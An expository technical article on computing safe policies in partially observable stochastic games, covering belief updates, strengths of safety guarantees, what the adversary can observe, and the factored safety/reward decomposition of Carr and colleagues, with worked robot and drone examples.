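# Safe policies in factored partially observable stochastic games: building a safety guarantee against an adversary, and judging one

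## The model and the kinds of safety claim

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several decision-makers acting in a world that changes partly by chance and that at least one of them sees only partly. Researchers use it for problems in robotics, computer security and air-traffic control, where an autonomous system must do its task alongside another party it does not control. A safe policy is a rule for choosing actions that keeps the system from a bad outcome, such as a collision or an empty battery, whatever the other party does.

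Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a system can ever reach a bad state, while planning and reinforcement learning look for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) combines the two for games with a particular structure. Its method first finds every action that cannot lead to a bad state, then looks for the most rewarding behaviour among those actions.

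### From one decision-maker to two players

The simplest model in the family is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, and in each state a decision-maker, the agent, picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, describe a robot travelling to a factory. The safe path always gets it there, while the risky path leaves it permanently stuck with probability 0.5.

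A stochastic game adds a second player to an MDP. Some states belong to the agent and the rest to an adversary, whose worst possible choices the agent must plan for. An MDP is a stochastic game in which the adversary owns no states. Carr and colleagues based one of their cases on NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity. The real helicopter is solar-powered, but theirs charges from the rover Perseverance, which has other tasks and periodically decides which of two charging points is live. Although the rover isn't hostile, treating it as an adversary covers everything it might do, without anyone having to predict its behavior.

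In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single agent again makes the decisions, but the state is hidden from it and it receives only observations, which may be vague or wrong. For instance, the helicopter collects rocks, some of which earn 25 points and some of which lose 25, and it can tell them apart only through a noisy sensor. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence.

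A POSG has both the second player and the limited view. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, give each player its own view of the state; Carr and colleagues include a random start, noisy observations and a reward. Put together, the turn-based game is the tuple

$$G=(S_1,S_2,A_1,A_2,P,I,Z_1,Z_2,O_1,O_2,R)$$

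with these parts:

- $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the finite sets of states in which the agent and the adversary, respectively, have the move. No state is in both, and $S$ stands for all of them together.
- $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the players' finite sets of actions.
- $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the player whose turn it is takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $I$ is the probability distribution from which chance draws the first state, a state of the agent.
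- $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the finite sets of observations that each player can receive.
- $O_1(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent observes $z$ when the state is $s$, and $O_2$ does the same job for the adversary.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward that the agent receives for action $a$ in state $s$.

The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the next state is drawn according to $P$. The adversary then picks an action in that state, another state is drawn, and the game continues this way forever. The resulting infinite sequence of states and actions is called a play. If $O_2$ always reveals the exact state to the adversary, the game is one-sided. Carr and colleagues study only this case, so they can omit $Z_2$ and $O_2$. In *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) let both players choose at the same time. The turn-based game is the special case of their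 version in which only one player's choice has any effect in each state.

### What the agent knows, and how it acts on it

A player's history is the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. A pure policy maps each history to an action, and a randomised policy maps each history to a probability distribution over actions. Partial observation restricts the agent because its policy must treat two plays the same if they look the same to it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines policies for a one-sided game, where the agent's policy takes in its own actions and observations, while the adversary's takes in every state so far, both players' actions and the agent's observations.

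Histories grow without limit, so planners compress them. In a POMDP the usual summary is the belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the current state given the history. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O_1(z\mid s')\,\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O_1(z\mid s'')\,\sum_{s}P(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after the action, before accounting for the observation. The factor $O_1(z\mid s')$ weights each state by the probability of observing $z$ there, and the denominator makes the resulting probabilities sum to one.

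The helicopter's sensor has a detection probability of 0.8. Suppose that it reads correctly with that probability whether the rock is good or bad, and that the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the rock is good. Checking a rock does not change it, so the prediction step leaves the belief alone. If the sensor then reads "good", the new belief is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}=0.8.$$

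A second "good" reading raises it to $0.64/0.68$, about 0.94. A "bad" reading in its place would have brought it back to 0.5.

In a game, the formula can require an unknown probability. Suppose the helicopter could not see which charging point was live. The sensor has a known error rate, but the probability that the rover switches is unknown. More generally, as Becker and Sunberg (2025) state in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, the distribution over states given one player's private history depends on the other players' policies, which are unknown at the outset.

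Without such numbers, the agent can still track the belief's support, which is the set of states it cannot rule out. To update the support after its own action, the agent collects every state that the action could lead to from some state in the old set. For the adversary's turn, it does the same with all of the adversary's actions. After an observation, it removes the states that could not have produced that observation. The noisy sensor's readings never rule out a state, so the rock's support stays {good, bad} through any number of readings, even as the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.94.

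With $n$ states there are infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, at most $2^n-1$. In a POMDP, the supports are enough to determine whether something happens with probability zero or one, and the method in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) is based on this fact. In *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger use the word "belief" for the set of possible states rather than the distribution.

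How much an agent has to remember depends on its task. A finite-memory policy keeps one of finitely many memory values, updates it with each observation, and chooses an action from the current value and observation. A memoryless policy has only one value, so it reacts to the latest observation alone. That is not enough for a helicopter that checks a rock, flies off to recharge and comes back. Chatterjee and colleagues report that an agent can stay out of bad states with certainty by remembering only the support of its belief. Reaching a target with probability one can take more memory, since Chatterjee and Doyen proved that a pure policy sometimes has to remember things that the support leaves out.

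### Four strengths of claim

The avoid set $B$ is the set of states that represent the bad outcome. For the helicopter, it contains every state in which the battery is at zero. The safety objective is that the play never enters $B$, and that name is used for four different guarantees. Let $\sigma$ be a policy of the agent, $\tau$ a policy of the adversary, and $\Pr^{\sigma,\tau}$ the probabilities that result when the agent follows $\sigma$ and the adversary follows $\tau$.

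| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Sure | There is a $\sigma$ such that, for every $\tau$, no possible play enters $B$. |
| Almost-sure | There is a $\sigma$ such that, for every $\tau$, $\Pr^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{never enter }B)=1$. |
| Limit-sure | For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\sigma$ such that, for every $\tau$, $\Pr^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{never enter }B)\ge 1-\varepsilon$. |
| Threshold | For a stated $p$, there is a $\sigma$ such that, for every $\tau$, $\Pr^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{enter }B)\le p$. |

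Under the sure claim, also called certain safety, a play counts as possible if each of its steps has a probability above zero, however small. The differences between the upper three rows are easiest to see when the goal is to reach something. If a drill works with probability one half at each try and the robot keeps trying, the drill will eventually work with probability one, but not surely, because an endless run of failures is a possible play.

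The helicopter and rock example also illustrates the limit-sure claim if we ignore the battery and require the helicopter to eventually declare, correctly, whether the rock is good or bad. If it keeps checking until one verdict leads the other by five readings, it will be wrong about once in 1,025 attempts. A longer lead can make the error probability arbitrarily small, but no policy can make it zero, because any declaration comes after finitely many readings, and a good rock and a bad rock can both produce any finite run of readings. When the objective is to stay out of an avoid set, however, the sure, almost-sure and limit-sure claims are equivalent.

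Writers define the threshold claim slightly differently. Baier and colleagues ask for a single policy that meets the threshold against every opponent. Latha and colleagues ask whether the value of the game, $\sup_\sigma\inf_\tau\Pr^{\sigma,\tau}$ of the objective, is at least the threshold. The agent's policies may approach this value without any of them attaining it. When the threshold is one, the first question becomes the almost-sure claim and the second becomes the limit-sure claim. For practical purposes, Baier and colleagues' stricter version is the useful one, because a robot has to run a particular policy.

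In every row the agent's policy comes before the adversary's, so the guarantee must hold against an adversary chosen with full knowledge of that policy. If the order were reversed, the claim could be true even when no single policy is safe against every adversary. Suppose a vehicle parks in the left or the right corridor, out of the robot's sight, and the robot then has to enter one of the two. Wherever the vehicle parks, some robot policy avoids it by taking the other corridor. But no single policy is safe in both cases, because the robot does not know where the vehicle is when it chooses.

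The corridors also show that randomisation can improve a safety guarantee. A robot that always goes left has no guarantee of avoiding the vehicle, which may always park on the left. A robot that tosses a fair coin avoids the vehicle with probability one half wherever it parks. The adversary cannot exploit the coin, because it cannot predict the toss even if it knows the policy.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that the agent does not need to randomise to achieve certain safety. Any surely safe randomised policy can be replaced with a pure one that, after each history, always picks some action to which the randomised policy gave positive probability. Every play possible under the pure policy was already possible under the randomised one, so none is bad. The adversary does not need to randomise either, for any of the four claims. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces a one-player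 problem, in which some pure policy does at least as well as any randomised one. Checking a proposed policy against pure adversaries is therefore enough.

Carr and colleagues require the almost-sure claim and, among the policies that satisfy it, look for the one with the highest expected discounted reward, $E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\right]$. Here $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy that has a positive probability of entering the avoid set is therefore ruled out, however high its reward.

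### The distance game

Another of Carr and colleagues' cases is a delivery drone that must never collide with the balloon that dispatches it or leave the area around the balloon where the two can see each other. A game whose state is a single number keeps the core of that requirement and is small enough to solve by hand.

A robot has to stay between 1 and 4 cells from another vehicle. At distance 0 the two have collided, and at distance 5 they have lost contact. The robot moves first and changes the distance by −1, 0 or +1. The vehicle then freely chooses one of the same three changes, and the two keep taking turns. Both see the distance at all times, and nothing is random. The robot fails as soon as the distance is 0 or 5, no matter whose move caused it, and succeeds only if that never happens.

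A state of this game is a pair $(d,t)$, where $d$ is the distance, from 0 to 5, and $t$ indicates whose turn it is. There are 12 states, four of them in the avoid set. Factoring a state, or writing it as variables, means describing it by separate quantities like these instead of giving each state its own name. We can then specify which variables an action changes and which ones matter for a given purpose. For example, the avoid set here depends only on $d$.

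## What the adversary can see, and when it changes the guarantee

In the distance game, both players always see the distance. Robots and the parties around them seldom see the situation equally well. Two ships that must not collide, one the agent and the other the adversary, illustrate the four possible cases.

| | The adversary sees the state | The adversary sees only observations |
|---|---|---|
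| The agent sees the state | Both ships have radar | Only the agent has radar |
| The agent sees only observations | Only the adversary has radar | Neither has radar, and there is fog |

In the one-sided games of Carr and colleagues, the adversary sees even the parts of the state that are hidden from the agent. In one of their cases, the agent is a car crossing a grid of streets and the adversary is a pedestrian. The state includes the colour of the traffic lights at every intersection, but the car sees only the lights straight ahead of it. The pedestrian in the model therefore knows the colour of lights several streets away, which no real pedestrian could.

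Here, sight means information about the state during play. A blind adversary receives no observations but may still know the agent's entire policy, just as a burglar can have read a guard's instructions without knowing where the guard is.

### A guarantee carries over to any adversary that sees less

If a policy $\sigma$ meets one of the four safety claims against an adversary that sees everything, it also meets that claim against an adversary that sees less, as long as the agent's observations stay the same. This is because the adversary that sees everything can imitate the one that sees less.

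Let $\tau$ be any policy of the poorly informed adversary. At each of its turns, the well-informed adversary looks at the true state, works out what the other would have observed there, and takes the action that $\tau$ prescribes after those observations. If the observations are noisy, it draws one at random with the probabilities $O_2(z\mid s)$ and remembers the result. Every play then has exactly the probability that it would have had under $\tau$. So if $T_{\text{less}}$ and $T_{\text{all}}$ are the sets of behaviours open to the two adversaries, $T_{\text{less}}$ is a part of $T_{\text{all}}$, and

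$$\inf_{\tau\in T_{\text{all}}}\Pr{}^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{never enter }B)\;\le\;\inf_{\tau\in T_{\text{less}}}\Pr{}^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{never enter }B).$$

The worst case over a larger set of adversary strategies cannot be better than the worst case over a smaller one. A sure safety guarantee against a well-informed adversary also holds against a poorly informed one, because the well-informed adversary can bring about every play that the poorly informed one can. A guaranteed minimum expected reward carries over in the same way.

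The designer doesn't have to find out whether the rover knows how much charge the helicopter has left, because a policy that is safe against a rover that knows is also safe against one that doesn't.

Chatterjee and Doyen point out that the argument also works in the other direction. If the agent cannot win when it sees everything and the adversary's view is limited, it cannot win when its own view is limited too. A game in which both views are limited can therefore be compared with two one-sided games, each of which is often easier to analyse. In the harder one, only the agent's view is limited, and in the easier one, only the adversary's is. If the agent wins the harder game, it wins the real one, and if it loses the easier game, it loses the real one. If it loses the harder game but wins the easier one, the comparison does not settle whether it wins the real game.

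A policy that is safe against one adversary may fail against another that sees more, for example if a blind adversary gains a sensor. Planning for an adversary that sees everything avoids this, but the agent may then needlessly refuse actions that only such an adversary could exploit. Whether this happens depends on which guarantee the agent seeks.

### Certain safety does not depend on the adversary's sight

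For certain safety, nothing is lost by assuming that the adversary sees everything. *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides* (Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert, 2018) gives the central result, for games where one player tries to reach a set of target states, the other tries to avoid them, and both see only signals. Either the avoiding player has a surely safe policy, or an opponent that picks its actions at random reaches the target with positive probability. Such an opponent doesn't use its observations, so it could just as well be blind.

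If a fixed agent policy $\sigma$ is almost-surely safe against a blind adversary, it is surely safe against one that sees everything. Suppose instead that, against the adversary that sees everything, some possible play under $\sigma$ enters the avoid set $B$. It does so after finitely many steps. If a blind adversary chooses uniformly among its $m$ actions at every turn, each step of the same play still has positive probability, because every action has probability $1/m$ and the other probabilities are unchanged. The product of these finitely many probabilities is positive, so the play enters $B$ with positive probability and $\sigma$ is not almost-surely safe against a blind adversary.

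In the distance game, suppose the robot starts at distance 2 and always keeps still, and fog hides the distance from the vehicle. A vehicle that could see the distance would close in twice and hit the robot. A vehicle in the fog that picks one of its three moves uniformly at random each round hits the robot within two rounds with probability $1/3\times 1/3=1/9$.

Against a pure policy, the adversary doesn't even need to randomize. In their survey, Chatterjee and colleagues describe an adversary that only counts turns. It picks a bad play in advance and carries out its own part turn by turn. Chance may prevent that play, but the play is possible, and that is enough to refute the claim that the policy is surely safe.

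Because this holds for each policy separately, an all-seeing adversary and a blind one rule out exactly the same policies. Carr and colleagues require almost-sure safety, and the adversary in their games doesn't affect the reward. The agent would therefore have the same safe policies, and the same best reward among them, if the adversary saw nothing. This applies to their example of a car and a pedestrian, where the pedestrian is unrealistically well informed. The same reasoning lets a planner looking for actions that are certain to be safe replace the adversary's choices with random ones.

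The limit-sure claim is harder to prove because it concerns an infinite sequence of policies. Each policy could carry a positive risk while the risks shrink towards zero along the sequence, as the helicopter's risk of misjudging a rock shrinks with every further check. With an avoid set, however, an agent can be safe by delaying forever. If a wrong verdict were the bad state, the helicopter could be surely safe by never giving a verdict. The proof needs a bound on how long an agent without a surely safe policy can postpone the first possible entry into the avoid set.

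The proof by Bertrand and colleagues contains such a limit. Adapted to turn-based games, it runs as follows.

1. List every belief support that the agent could have at its turn, leaving out those that contain a state in $B$.
2. Cross a support off the list if every action of the agent is dangerous there. An action is dangerous if the play could enter $B$ before the agent's next turn, or if some observation could leave the agent with a support that is already off the list.
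3. Go through the list again and again until a pass crosses nothing off.

A support that stays on the list has an action that cannot lead into $B$ this round and always leaves the agent with another support on the list, so an agent that keeps taking such actions is surely safe. If the agent has no surely safe policy, its first observation may therefore leave it with a support crossed off in some pass $k$. Whatever action it then takes, either the play could enter $B$ in that round or some observation leaves it with a support crossed off in an earlier pass. Along some possible play, the pass number falls each round until the play enters $B$, which happens within $k$ rounds. Each pass crosses off at least one support, and a game with $n$ states has fewer than $2^n$ supports. Every pure policy therefore has a bad play of at most $N$ rounds, where $N<2^n$ is the same for all policies.

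It remains to put a number on the probability of that play when the blind adversary chooses uniformly. Let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability, $q$ the smallest positive probability of an observation of the agent, and $p_0$ the smallest positive probability that a state has of being the starting state. A round contains one observation, one transition after the agent's action, one choice by the adversary and one transition after that choice. The play therefore has a probability of at least

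$$c=p_0\left(\frac{q\,p^2}{m}\right)^{N}.$$

If the starting state is known and the state determines what the agent observes, $p_0$ and $q$ are both 1 and the bound is $(p^2/m)^N$. The games in Carr and colleagues' work have a noisy sensor, so their bound includes the factor $q$. In either case $c$ does not depend on the agent's policy, so no pure policy is safe with probability above $1-c$, and the limit-sure claim fails for every $\varepsilon$ smaller than $c$.

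The agent can't get below this bound by randomising. Once the blind adversary's behaviour is fixed, it is another source of chance, and the agent faces a POMDP. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) proves that in a POMDP the probability of any outcome under a randomised policy is an average of its probabilities under pure policies. In the proof, the agent makes all its random draws before play begins, as an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and reads off the next number whenever it needs one. Each fixed sequence gives a pure policy, and averaging over the sequences gives back the randomised policy. Every pure policy enters $B$ with probability at least $c$, so the randomised policy does too.

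A single adversary threatens all the pure policies at once, so it does not need to know which one it is facing. If it did, the agent could confuse it by mixing them.

Sure safety against an adversary that sees everything is the strongest claim, and it implies the weakest, limit-sure safety against a blind adversary. The bound shows that the weakest claim also implies that a surely safe policy exists. These two claims are therefore equivalent to each other and to every claim in between, however much the adversary can see.

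When the agent sees the state, certain safety is the same problem whether or not the adversary also sees the state, and Chatterjee and colleagues report that an algorithm can solve this problem in time proportional to the size of the game. When the agent's view is limited, every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, whatever the adversary sees.

The constant $c$ can be extremely small, however. For a game with 12 states, the proof allows $N$ to be as large as 4,095. With three adversary actions and no randomness in the transitions, $c$ would then be less than $10^{-1900}$. An agent that cannot rule out disaster may therefore still be very unlikely to meet it, and how unlikely depends on what the adversary can see.

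### The hiding game

Suppose an agent hides in one of ten rooms, and the adversary then searches one room. If the adversary picks the agent's room, the agent is caught. Otherwise they play another round, and the agent may move to any room. The avoid set consists of the states in which the agent has been caught, and the agent is safe if it is still free after 20 rounds. No policy is certain to keep it safe, so we can only make the threshold claim.

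An adversary that sees the state searches the right room in the first round, so the agent's probability of staying free is zero. Randomising doesn't help, because the adversary sees the result of the draw before searching.

Against a blind adversary, the agent can pick a room uniformly at random each round. Whichever room the adversary searches, the agent escapes with probability 0.9, so it survives all 20 rounds with probability $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12. The agent can't guarantee a better chance, because a blind adversary that also picks rooms uniformly at random catches it with probability 0.1 each round, wherever the agent hides.

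Most adversaries are somewhere in between. Suppose the adversary receives a signal each round that shows the agent's room with probability $r$ and otherwise shows one of the nine other rooms at random. With $r=0.1$ the signal is worthless, because it is equally likely to show any room. With a larger $r$, the adversary does best to search the room shown, and it finds the agent with probability $r$. An agent that hides uniformly at random therefore escapes with probability $1-r$ a round, and no policy can guarantee more.

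| How often the signal is right | Safe for one round | Safe for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (blind) | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 1 (sees the state) | 0 | 0 |

Planning for an adversary that sees everything gives a guarantee of zero, which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide whether to send the agent in. Planning for a blind adversary can greatly overstate the agent's safety. If a designer promises 0.12 and the adversary turns out to have a signal that is right only one time in five, the promise is about ten times too high. So for threshold safety, unlike certain safety, someone has to find out what the adversary can see, or at least put an upper limit on it.

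As with the two corridors, the agent's guarantee depends on its draws being random and staying secret until the search is over. If the adversary could read a list of all 20 rooms drawn in advance, or guess the seed of the agent's random number generator, the guarantee would be zero again. Rooms from past rounds don't need to stay secret, because the draws are independent and past rooms don't help the adversary predict the next one.

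Randomising helps only because the adversary chooses its policy in response to the agent's. If the searcher followed a fixed, known routine, the game would be a POMDP, and some pure hiding policy would do at least as well as any randomised one, by the averaging argument from *Randomness for Free*.

The order of the moves matters as much as what the adversary can see. In *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020), the players choose actions simultaneously, and the better-informed player knows the full state and history but not the action the other is about to take. If the players in the hiding game also chose simultaneously, an adversary with that much information would know only where the agent had been, and the agent would again escape with probability 0.9 per round.

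*Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee et al.) shows how a turn-based game can reproduce simultaneous moves. The player with the full view moves first, and the other player moves second without seeing the first move, so moving second gives no advantage. In the hiding game, the adversary would commit to a room, and the agent would then hide without knowing which one. The guarantee is zero if the model lets the agent hide first and gives the adversary full sight, and 0.9 a round if the adversary must commit first. The right model depends on whether the real searcher can still change rooms after the agent has hidden.

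The agent can ignore what the adversary believes in a game this symmetrical, but not in general. Bertrand and colleagues show that when certain safety is out of reach, an avoiding player that wants at least some chance of escape has to guess what its opponent believes. The policy they construct tracks a possible state together with a set of states that the opponent might consider possible. Their procedure for deciding whether such a policy exists takes doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for deciding whether the avoiding player can be surely safe. Chatterjee and colleagues report that no algorithm can decide, for every partially observable game, whether a policy can meet a stated probability threshold for safety, even when there is no adversary.

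### What it takes to exploit a blind adversary

An agent that sees more than its adversary has an advantage, which it uses in the hiding game by choosing rooms at random. A controller with no source of random numbers can't do this and must use a pure policy. Chatterjee and Doyen asked how much memory an agent needs when it sees more than its adversary. Their results apply to agents that must reach a target rather than stay out of an avoid set, and the surprising result is for pure policies.

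Suppose an agent has to get through one of two doors. The adversary bars one before each attempt and cannot see the agent. If the agent picks the barred door, it has to try again. An agent that chooses by coin toss each time eventually gets through with probability one, and it needs no memory. An agent that always picks the same door may never get through, because the adversary knows its policy and can keep that door barred.

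Now suppose that, before each attempt, the environment randomly sends the agent down one of two corridors, and the adversary cannot tell which. A pure policy can go to the left door after the first corridor and to the right door after the second. The choice of door then looks like a coin toss to the adversary, because it depends on a random event that only the agent saw. For this to work, the agent must remember which corridor it took until it reaches the doors.

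One bit of memory is enough here. Chatterjee and Doyen proved that, in general, a pure policy can need memory of non-elementary size when the agent sees everything and the adversary does not. No fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds this size, because the height of the tower $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$ grows with the game. A tower of five 2s is already a number with 19,729 digits. When the adversary sees everything and the agent does not, exponential memory is enough. They call the result counter-intuitive because the better-informed agent needs more memory. That agent can win from more states than a poorly informed one, but the policies that do so are much harder to carry out.

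The table gives the memory needed to reach a target with probability one. A randomising agent may or may not see which action it has drawn, and this makes a large difference when both players have limited views.

| Who sees the state | Pure policy | Randomised, agent sees its own draws | Randomised, agent does not see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the adversary | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
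| Only the agent | Non-elementary | None | None |
| Neither | At least non-elementary, but finite | Exponential | At least non-elementary, but finite |

For the case in the lower right entry, earlier work had claimed that exponential memory was enough and that the agent only had to remember the support of its belief. Chatterjee and Doyen showed that both claims were wrong.

If an agent that sees the state can achieve safety with certainty, it can do so with a pure policy that has no memory. The adversary's limited view makes no difference in this case, so the game can be treated as one in which both players see everything.

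## Splitting the state into a safety part and a reward part

Guaranteeing safety with certainty takes a lot of computation when the agent observes only part of the state. Carr and colleagues avoid this in games where the hidden variables don't affect safety. In their example, a helicopter always observes its remaining charge, so it can work out which actions are safe without considering the hidden variables, which describe the rocks.

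### The factored state and the two assumptions

Carr and colleagues write a state as $s=(x^r,x^s,y,t)$, where each of the first three letters can stand for several variables:

- $x^r$ is the hidden part, which matters for the reward. For the helicopter it includes whether each rock is good or bad.
- $x^s$ is the part that matters for safety and that the agent moves and sees exactly, such as its charge.
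- $y$ is the part that the adversary moves, such as the live charging point. The agent sees it exactly.
- $t$ says whose turn it is.

$x$ stands for $x^r$ and $x^s$ together. Work on cooperating agents uses "factored" in the same sense. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011), for instance, uses a dynamic Bayesian network to describe how the variables change. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it influences at the next step.

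Game theorists also use "factored" to describe how observations are split. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) defines a factored-observation stochastic game, which splits what the players see but not the state. In the version in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021), each player receives a private observation and a public one that goes to everybody. In poker, for example, the cards on the table are public and each hand is private. This split helps players reason about what the others know, but it doesn't separate safety from reward.

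The reward separability assumption keeps the adversary away from the reward. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the parts of $P$ that apply on the agent's and the adversary's turns, and $\mathrm{Dist}(Y)$ the set of probability distributions over $Y$. The assumption is

$$P_2:Y\times A_2\to\mathrm{Dist}(Y),\qquad O_1:X\to\mathrm{Dist}(Z_1),\qquad R:X\times A_1\to\mathbb{R}.$$

The adversary's action changes only $y$, and the new $y$ depends only on the old $y$ and that action. The agent's observation depends only on $x$, and its reward only on $x$ and its own action. Chance also draws the starting state from a distribution over $x$.

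The safety separability assumption keeps the hidden part away from the danger:

$$P_1:X^r\times X^s\times A_1\to\mathrm{Dist}(X^r\times X^s),\qquad O_1:X^r\to\mathrm{Dist}(Z_1).$$

The agent's actions change only $x$, and its noisy observations concern only $x^r$. The avoid set $B$ must not depend on $x^r$, so if a state is in $B$, every state that differs from it only in $x^r$ is too.

Each assumption is meant to justify a projection. Dropping $y$ and the turn leaves a POMDP for the reward, with no adversary in it because nothing the adversary does affects $x$. Dropping $x^r$ leaves a stochastic game for safety, in which both players see everything. To project, one adds up the probabilities of all next states that look the same once the dropped variable is gone. For the safety game this gives

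$$P^s(\bar x^s,\bar y,\bar t\mid x^s,y,t,a)=\sum_{\bar x^r}P(\bar x^r,\bar x^s,\bar y,\bar t\mid x^r,x^s,y,t,a),$$

where the bars mark next values. The present value of $x^r$ appears on the right but not on the left, so the definition works only if the sum is the same for every $x^r$.

### Where the formulas and the examples disagree

Carr and colleagues say that the agent's actions can change $x$ and $y$ at once, and they illustrate the reward assumption with an action that does. Under the formula for $P_1$, however, the agent cannot change $y$. The agent's action also changes both in their illustration of the safety projection. The first illustration might describe a wider class of games, since it comes before the safety assumption, but the second comes after that assumption.

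The delivery drone is an example of this conflict, because two ways of choosing its variables each violate one of the conditions. Its $x$ is its location in the city, which it does not know, and its $y$ is its position relative to the balloon, which it can see. Flying one cell east changes both. If $y$ were the balloon's own location instead, the drone would move only $x$ and the balloon only $y$, but whether the two have collided would then depend on $x$ as well, so the avoid set would no longer ignore the hidden part.

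In another respect the formula for $P_1$ is too permissive, because it lets the next $x^s$ depend on the hidden $x^r$. Suppose that sampling a good rock used one unit of charge and sampling a bad one used two. This fits the safety assumption as written. But a helicopter with two units left would have one unit after sampling a good rock and none after sampling a bad one, so the sum above would depend on the rock and the projected game would be undefined.

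### What the safety half needs

It turns out not to matter whose action moves which variable. Let $u$ stand for the variables chosen for the safety part, including the turn, and $v$ for all the others. The safety projection works under three conditions:

- **Readable:** the value of $u$ settles whether the state is in the avoid set.
- **Closed:** for every action $a$ of either player, the probability $P(u'\mid u,v,a)$ of each next value $u'$ is the same for all $v$.
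- **Observed:** the agent knows $u$ exactly at the start and at each of its turns.

The drone's relative position can meet all three, because its next value depends only on its present value and on the two players' moves.

Closure makes the projection well defined because the sum gives the same $P^s(u'\mid u,a)$ for every $v$. These probabilities add up to one over all $u'$. Since both players see $u$, the result is an ordinary, fully observable stochastic game.

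The small game also correctly determines whether the agent can be certain of staying safe. The agent can carry out any small-game policy in the real game because it sees $u$. The adversary's choices in the real game may depend on $v$, but $v$ has no influence on $u$, so the adversary cannot produce any sequence of $u$-values that is impossible in the small game. The agent also loses nothing by ignoring $v$. If it cannot be certain of staying safe from some $u$ in the small game, then every action from that $u$ leaves a possible path into the avoid set, whatever $v$ is.

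For certain safety, an even looser form of closure is enough, in which $v$ does not affect which next values of $u$ are possible. Suppose rocks of either sort could use up one or two units, and bad rocks were more likely to use up two. The hidden difference between rocks would then change only the probabilities, which does not affect whether safety is certain.

Similarly, the reward variables must determine the reward, and their next values must depend only on their current values and the agent's action. The formulas leave out a further requirement, that the safety variables the agent sees must not give it extra information about the hidden reward variables. Suppose wind sometimes pushes the drone off course. The drone could sometimes detect this by watching the balloon, and so learn something about its own location, but the projected POMDP leaves the balloon out. The best policy for that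 POMDP would still earn the reward the POMDP predicts, but a drone that used the extra information might earn more.

Researchers had separated observed from unobserved variables well before this. Ong, Png and colleagues (2009), in *POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, consider an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 24 headings. A belief over all 12,000 combinations is a point in a 12,000-dimensional space. If the vehicle's instruments give depth and heading exactly, the planner can work with 120 separate spaces of 100 dimensions each.

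Carr and colleagues take their observed and hidden features from this line of work, but mixed observability alone does not justify the safety projection. In the model of Ong and colleagues, the observed part moves with probability $p(x'\mid x,y,a)$, where $y$ is now the hidden part, so its next value can depend on the hidden part. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) uses the same form. For example, a vehicle may have a perfect depth gauge but sink at a rate that depends on its hidden location, in which case its depth is observed but not closed. Ong and colleagues show that any POMDP can be rewritten to have an observed part, by taking the latest sensor reading as one variable and the hidden remainder as the other, but there may be no observed part that is also closed and determines the avoid set.

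### A procedure for finding the split

Given a model with explicit variables, a short search finds the safety part:

1. List every variable that the definition of the avoid set mentions.
2. Add every variable whose present value can affect the next value of a listed one, under some action of either player.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. Check that the agent sees every listed variable exactly.

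In a dynamic Bayesian network, step 2 follows the arrows backwards. The search uses only the arrows, so it takes little compute even when the game has a huge number of states. It finds the smallest closed list containing the avoid set's variables, because any such list must include everything step 2 adds.

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The avoid set mentions a hidden variable | The agent may be unable to tell a safe state from a bad one |
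| Step 2 adds a hidden variable | The agent can recognise a bad state but cannot always foresee which actions lead there |
| The list grows to take in almost every variable | The projection is valid but saves little work |
| The same search, started from the reward, adds a variable that the adversary moves | The reward problem is still a game and not a POMDP |

In the cases with a hidden variable, the agent has to reason about belief supports or treat the hidden influence as one more choice of the adversary. Looking for better variables first may make this unnecessary. For the drone, the search fails immediately with absolute coordinates because the avoid set depends on the drone's own hidden location, but it can succeed with relative coordinates.

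Kumar, Fishman and colleagues (2020), in *Task Scoping*, give a similar algorithm for deterministic planning without an adversary. It starts from the goal and adds the variables that useful actions depend on, until no more are needed. They prove that plans for the reduced problem also work in the original, and that the reduced problem keeps at least one optimal plan. In one Minecraft task, a planner took over 57 minutes with the full model and just over 3.5 minutes with the irrelevant parts removed.

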